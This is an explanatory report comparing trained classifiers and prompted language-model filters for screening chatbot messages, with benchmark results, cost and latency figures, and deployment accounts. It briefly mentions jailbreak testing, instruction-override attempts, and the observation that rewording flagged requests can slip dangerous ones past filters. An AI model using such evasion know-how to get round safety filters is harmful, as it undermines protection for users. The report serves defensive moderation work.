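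These averages may overstate how well HaloGuard would do on new traffic. Its developers imitated the style of the training portions of four of the seven benchmarks when they wrote their own examples, although they excluded the test portions. HaloGuard also did well on OpenAI's moderation texts, which weren't among those sources, so familiarity with the benchmarks' style can't explain its whole lead.

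Long messages are harder for HaloGuard. Its developers trained it on inputs of up to 1,200 tokens. They suggest splitting longer ones into overlapping windows and flagging the whole input if any window is unsafe. A 19,300-token input, the average in Anthropic's sample, would need about 32 windows of 1,200 tokens if each overlapped half of the last. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly flag more than a quarter of harmless inputs of that length. The developers recommend splitting inputs mainly for checks that run in the background.

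GLiGuard takes its label names as part of its input, as a prompted language model does, but it scores the labels instead of writing an answer token by token. The task and label names come before the message, with a marker in front of each label. The model processes all of this together, so its representation of each marker depends on both the label and the message. A small network then turns each representation into a score. One pass gives the safety verdict and scores for all 14 harm categories.

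The developers trained GLiGuard with some labels randomly removed, so an operator can request only the labels they need. The design could in principle accept new labels too, but *GLiGuard* leaves tests of other moderation schemes to future work.

On five sets of prompts, GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for PolyGuard-Qwen, the best model in the paper and more than 20 times its size. HaloGuard's smaller version averages 93.2% on the same five sets. GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. On one A100 graphics processor, the time for a single input in milliseconds was:

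| Model | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion parameters | 26 | 73 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | 85 | 314 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 421 | 454 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 426 | 486 |

GLiGuard's headline result of 16.6 times lower latency is relative to the larger Qwen3Guard on 64-token inputs, and the ratio falls to 6.6 on 1,024-token inputs. The two Qwen3Guard models take almost the same time despite their different sizes, and the much larger ShieldGemma is faster than both because it writes only one token. So an operator could get much of this speedup by reading the verdict from the first token of an ordinary guard model.

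GLiGuard's mistakes show what a very small classifier can get wrong. It flagged "I can also charge people for a newsletter?" as a crime and "Her email inbox." as a violation of privacy. The developers attribute many of these false alarms to words that often appear in harmful messages. GLiGuard also missed some harmful requests inside long fictional stories.

None of these three papers compares its small model with a current general-purpose model that has the operator's policy in its prompt. They show that small trained guards can perform about as well as larger ones, which helps in choosing among guards but not in deciding between a trained guard and a prompted model.

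### When the policy changes

An operator can deploy a prompted filter before anyone has labelled a message. Suppose the operator of a homework chatbot learns in the morning that pupils are asking about a dangerous new challenge. The operator can add a sentence to the policy, write a few examples of allowed and disallowed messages, check the filter's decisions on a few dozen messages and have it running that afternoon. There may not yet be enough real messages about the challenge to train a classifier.

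Collecting dangerous messages is slow even for established categories. If 0.5% of traffic is dangerous, a reviewer would have to read about 800,000 random messages to find 4,000 dangerous ones, the number of removed comments that Zhan and colleagues used for each community. An operator can speed this up by reviewing messages that an existing filter flags as suspicious, but the dataset will then lack the kinds of dangerous messages that the filter misses.

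Synthetic data avoids the search, as HaloGuard's developers and Anthropic showed. The computing is also manageable. The smaller HaloGuard model took eight hours to train on two H100 graphics processors. Most of the work is generating and checking the data, then testing the new model. HaloGuard's developers had to remove refusals, faulty translations and examples that were meant to be harmless but gave dangerous instructions.

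Zhan and colleagues tested each small trained model on communities whose policies it hadn't been trained on, and its accuracy usually fell. On a film community, the transferred models averaged 69%, compared with 80% for zero-shot GPT-4o. On a community for public interviews, they averaged 64%, compared with 73%. On a science community, they did slightly better than GPT-4o, with 58% against 54%. The transferred models still had their old community's rules in the prompt, so these results give some idea of how a classifier performs when its policy is outdated, but not of how well it would follow a new one.

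Prompted filters can also change when the operator doesn't want them to. In the same study, GPT-4o's recall with the same prompt fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between its May and August 2024 versions. An operator who uses a provider's model should specify the exact version where possible and repeat the tests before moving to a new one. A classifier whose weights the operator stores stays the same until the operator replaces it.

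### Choosing between training and prompting

The evidence favours training a classifier when the policy is stable, the operator has thousands of reliable labels from similar traffic, and the filter must wrongly flag only a very small share of safe messages. Training may also suit policies whose written rules leave a lot to judgement, because past decisions show how people apply them. Cost is a weaker reason to train than it was in 2024. The cached few-shot prompt described earlier costs $22.50 per million short messages, so an operator with modest traffic might never save enough to pay for building a dataset. Very heavy traffic or a strict limit on delay can still justify a small trained model.

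Prompting is better supported when the filter is new, the policy changes often, or a category is too rare to supply many examples. The operator should be able to state the rules clearly, since a few examples can't replace thousands of past decisions. If the policy covers only common kinds of harm, an existing guard model is worth testing before prompting a model or training a classifier.

Operators can also combine the two approaches. An operator with a trained classifier can add a prompted check for a new category and remove it once the classifier has learned that category from reviewed messages. The prompted model can also suggest labels for those messages, but people should check them, or the classifier will learn the prompted model's mistakes.

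An operator with only a few hundred labeled messages has less evidence for choosing between a prompted filter and a trained classifier. A sensible approach is to put a handful of the messages in a few-shot prompt, set aside at least half for testing, and train a simple classifier on an open model's activations for the rest. Training it takes very little computing, and the operator can then compare both filters on the test messages at the same false positive rate.

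## What operators report from deployed filters

Operators seldom publish a test of that kind from their own systems. Their accounts cover things benchmarks leave out, such as what real users type, how many alerts people have to review and how much delay is acceptable in a product. These accounts can't establish a filter's recall, because operators can't count the dangerous messages that went unnoticed. Operators also tend to change the model, the prompt and the examples together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the examples.

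### Yelp's trained filter

Yelp, a website for reviews of local businesses, has an assistant that answers questions such as whether a restaurant's patio is heated. Yelp's *Building BAA from prototype to product* (2026) describes the classifier that filters incoming questions. Yelp's engineers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to give each question one or more labels. Some labels mark unsafe questions, such as attempts to override the assistant's instructions or requests for help with illegal acts. When the filter flags a question, the user gets a prewritten reply that suggests asking about the business instead.

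The training set held a few thousand labelled questions, about half of them legitimate. The engineers wrote some by hand and had a language model produce variations. They spent most of their time on ambiguous and borderline questions, until they were satisfied with the balance between precision and recall. They did not publish either figure. Early models had learned the engineers' phrasing too closely, so the engineers added questions that customers had posted on business pages.

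Yelp also says it didn't simply prompt a large model because large models were too slow, although they did well with little prompting. Small models became less stable as their prompts grew. The engineers give no measurements, but this is a reason to be cautious about putting many examples in a small filter's prompt.

The filter runs at the same time as the steps that prepare an answer, including a second classifier that checks whether the question is about the business. If the filter rejects the question, the software cancels the other steps. Running them in parallel hides most of the filter's delay but wastes a little computing on rejected questions. The engineers had to keep updating the labels after training because users kept asking new kinds of questions.

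Thumbtack, which connects customers with tradespeople, first tried prompting a model to filter messages between people. ZenML's *Fine-tuned LLM for Message Content Moderation and Trust & Safety* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.56 for the prompted model and 0.93 for a fine-tuned one. If this is the AUROC described earlier, the prompted model ranked messages hardly better than chance. That may have more to do with the particular prompt than with prompting in general. In production, a cheaper model screens every message first and sends only the suspicious ones, about 20%, to the fine-tuned model.

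### A fast filter followed by a slow one

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small trained classifiers select content that might matter, and a slower reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then checks it against a written policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are an open version of this approach. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power.

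The first stage needs very high recall, because the second can clear a false alarm but can't recover a message it never receives. Suppose that the first stage has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 10%, and that the second has a recall of 92% and wrongly flags 5% of the safe messages it reads. For a million messages, 0.5% of them dangerous, the result is:

| | Dangerous messages | Safe messages |
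|---|---|---|
| Sent by users | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Selected by the first stage | 4,900 | 99,500 |
| Blocked by the second stage | 4,508 | 4,975 |

The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%. The slow model processes about a tenth of the traffic, and the pair wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe messages. The slow model's assumed 5% false-positive rate is probably optimistic, because safe messages that the first stage wrongly flagged are harder to classify than ordinary ones.

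Multiplying the recalls assumes that the two stages miss messages independently. In practice, a well-disguised request may fool both, which makes the combined recall slightly higher than the product. The combined recall would be 92% if the second stage would also have missed every message the first one missed, and 90% if it would have caught them all. The assumption therefore matters little here, but two stages in sequence can never catch more than the weaker one would alone.

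Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the same design for checking a user's message and the chatbot's reply together. A single classifier that read both cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests by human attackers but needed 50% more computing. Putting a smaller classifier in front reduced the computing needed. The smaller classifier can raise more false alarms without annoying users because its flags only trigger a closer look.

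OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a product that browses the web and acts for its users, gives measured results for a deployed two-stage filter. The first stage decides whether text concerns biology, with a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The second stage, a reasoning model, detects real help with biological weapons or similarly risky work, with a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI chose to favour recall and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

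Multiplying these two recalls gives 80%, but that isn't the system's recall, because the first test used text resembling ordinary traffic and the second used deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The reasoning model therefore probably catches more in normal use. The system checks the agent's output as well as users' messages.

To avoid making users wait, OpenAI sometimes lets the reply begin while Safety Reasoner is still working, and steps in if it finds a problem. By then the user may have read part of a harmful answer. The chatbot has also already received the message, so in these cases the second stage is not strictly an incoming filter.

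### A maths tutor with 8,000 students

The fullest published record of what a filter flagged comes from Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor for students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes adding a short conversation with GPT-3.5 to Rori about how practice improves ability. A filter checked every student message and every reply.

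The filter first checked for unambiguous swear words, then used OpenAI's moderation model, a trained classifier that scores each message in 11 fixed categories on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set the thresholds by having 17 educators and designers try to provoke the chatbot. In 57 conversations, the testers identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged.

If a message fell into a low-risk category, such as insults, the software removed it from the conversation and asked the student to continue more appropriately. If it fell into a high-risk category, such as signs of self-harm, the software ended the conversation, told the student that a person needed to review the message, and emailed the team.

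| | Classroom test | Field deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 | February to May 2024 |
| Students | 109 | 8,168 |
| Conversations | 252 | 8,755 |
| Messages, including replies | 3,722 | 126,278 |
| Conversations with a flagged message | 0 | 27 |

In the field deployment, the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 student messages. The high-scoring ones were mostly harassing or sexual. The researchers judged that every flagged message deserved some correction, so by that standard there were no false alarms. The filter did rate one message too high, treating its violent language as a high risk although it showed no sign of self-harm and needed only a request to rephrase.

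Levonian and Henkel also looked for messages the filter had missed, which few operators report doing. They read 100 random conversations from the classroom test and found none. That result is still compatible with misses in up to about 3% of conversations. Only 0.3% of the later field conversations contained a flagged message, so the sample was too small to rule out misses at a similar rate.

A second check covered the 48 unflagged conversations in the field deployment that contained a message with a score of at least 0.1. Of these, 40 included a message that called for caution or correction. The filter had flagged only 27 of the 67 conversations known to contain such a message, or about 40%. The true share could be lower, since the check left out unflagged conversations with lower scores. Little harm followed, because GPT-3.5 itself corrected the student appropriately in 37 of the 40 cases,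 so a lenient filter can be good enough if the chatbot handles mild cases well.

The conversation was also unusually safe because the chatbot asked the questions, stayed on one topic and stopped after about ten turns. A general chatbot would probably receive more dangerous messages. *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same data, reports that the team had not yet needed its procedure for serious disclosures, such as sexual abuse or suicidal thoughts.

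### Prompted filters in schools and government

MagicSchool, which provides AI tools to schools, runs a prompted filter on a much larger scale. In an interview on Anthropic's website, *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*, two MagicSchool employees describe a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 that looks for self-harm and mental distress in 8 to 10 million student messages a month. A flag alerts the teacher, and a separate chatbot still replies to the student. MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* describes urgent alerts for a counsellor or administrator and others that a teacher can read later. The system is also meant to separate personal statements from academic work, so that an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* doesn't raise a false alarm.

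MagicSchool reports that after a few rewrites of the prompt, its filter raised about a third as many false alarms as ready-made moderation services. Both the model and the instructions differ in this comparison. The company gives no false positive rate or recall, and a filter can also reduce false alarms by missing more students in distress. False alarms mattered so much to the company because it handles nine million messages a month, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would send teachers about 9,000 mistaken alerts a month.

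A ready-made moderation service can block harmless messages. Skill Struck, another school chatbot company, sends messages through OpenAI's moderation model before they reach Claude, and warns in *Why are my student's chats getting flagged?* that this can block stories about horror, death or monsters. It advises rewording the request or adding an educational reason. This helps a pupil who is writing a ghost story, but it would also help someone disguise a dangerous request.

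Britain's Government Digital Service uses a prompted language model to check questions sent to GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for taxes, benefits and other public services. The check is a separate call to the model that returns "pass" or "fail", depending on whether the question is a jailbreak attempt. The agency's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes another step, in which a model classifies what the user wants and keeps the assistant from answering harmful or irrelevant questions.

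*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked the assistant 26,000 questions in two public trials. A news summary, daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, adds that it resisted 508 adversarial attempts, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks got through.

Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* describes how the project's developers designed the checks on the assistant's answers. They decided not to fine-tune a model and acknowledged that they would therefore have no evidence for comparing that approach with their own. They left assessing the false positive rate until after launch.

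### Anthropic's advice to developers

Anthropic's advice to screen messages with a small model, described at the start, includes no error rates, so operators can't tell from it how accurate their filter will be. On the same page, Anthropic suggests giving a screening model known jailbreak phrases as examples, which makes the prompt few-shot, and restricting or banning users who repeatedly try to get past the safeguards.

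A longer guide, Anthropic's *Content moderation*, tells developers to begin by collecting messages the filter should allow and messages it should flag, including difficult ones. It also suggests asking the model for one of four risk levels instead of a yes or no. The software can then block high-risk messages and flag users who send many medium-risk ones for human review.

An example in the guide shows why the collected messages are worth keeping. The guide lists "It is a great time to invest in gold!" among the comments to allow, and a prompt with only category names lets it through. When the developer adds definitions, one of which covers financial advice, the model flags the comment. This is a false alarm by the guide's own list, though the guide presents it as the result of a clearer definition. An operator who reran the collected messages through the filter after the edit would notice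 the conflict and could correct either the definition or the list.

### Whether a written policy is stable enough

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt is too unstable to govern moderation alone. Their technical reasons are that models don't follow instructions reliably and that users can insert their own instructions. The operator's prompt also ranks below the model developer's rules, so a policy that looks binding is only one of several instructions. They call for testing how sensitive verdicts are to the prompt and for letting people contest decisions.

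The paper contains no new experiment and is mainly about online communities, but results on filters support its main point. Rewording a question shifted the scores in Weng and colleagues' tests, and GPT-4o's recall dropped by 11 points between two versions in Zhan and colleagues' study. Neumann and colleagues go further and say that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions. A chatbot's operator can hardly follow this for every message, because the user is waiting for a reply, but people can still check a sample of verdicts and reconsider those that users dispute.

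### Monitoring after deployment

To find misses, the operator needs people to label some of the messages that the filter passed. One of Rori's researchers, levon003, describes in *LLM chat monitoring dashboard* (2024) a report that displays the three messages just above the threshold and the three just below it. A person can read these six in a minute and see whether the threshold is badly placed. They won't include a dangerous message that the filter scored very low, so the operator also needs a random sample.

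In the earlier example, the filter caught 4,500 dangerous messages and missed 500 among the 975,600 it passed. Suppose that 20,000 of the passed messages scored just below the threshold and that 300 of them were dangerous. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these would find about 15 dangerous messages and estimate a total of 300. The other 200 misses are spread among 955,600 messages, and a random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none. But finding none in 1,000 is compatible with up to 0.3% of those messages being dangerous, or almost 2,900. The operator would know only that recall was between about 59% and 94%.

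A larger random sample narrows that range. A slower, stronger model can also read many more of the passed messages, with people checking only the ones it flags, although this won't find what both models miss. Operators can also learn from deliberate attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many harmful requests in early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI then patched them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* reports that the company's safeguards had an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from testers attempting new tasks related to biological threats. That figure covers only attacks the testers thought of.

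After every change to the prompt or the model, the operator should rerun the same labelled messages and compare the individual verdicts as well as the totals. Running a few rewordings of the prompt on these messages is an easy way to do the sensitivity test that Neumann and colleagues recommend. If small changes in wording alter many verdicts, the filter needs a clearer policy or a different model. The operator also has to add messages to the test set as users change. Yelp's engineers searched the logs of small launches for kinds of questions they hadn't expected.

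Letting users appeal blocked messages helps operators find false alarms. A reviewer who overturns a block can add the message to the test set as a hard negative. Anthropic also advises telling users why the filter flagged their message and how to rephrase it, but a detailed explanation can help attackers too. The number of successful appeals understates the number of false alarms, because many wrongly blocked users will rephrase or leave instead of appealing. Appeals also don't reveal dangerous messages that the filter missed.

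For the most serious categories, the operator can arrange a review without waiting for an appeal, as Rori's team did. This was easy for Rori's team because their filter marked only one of 54,384 student messages as high risk. An operator whose filter flags 24,400 messages in a million would need a large staff to review them all.
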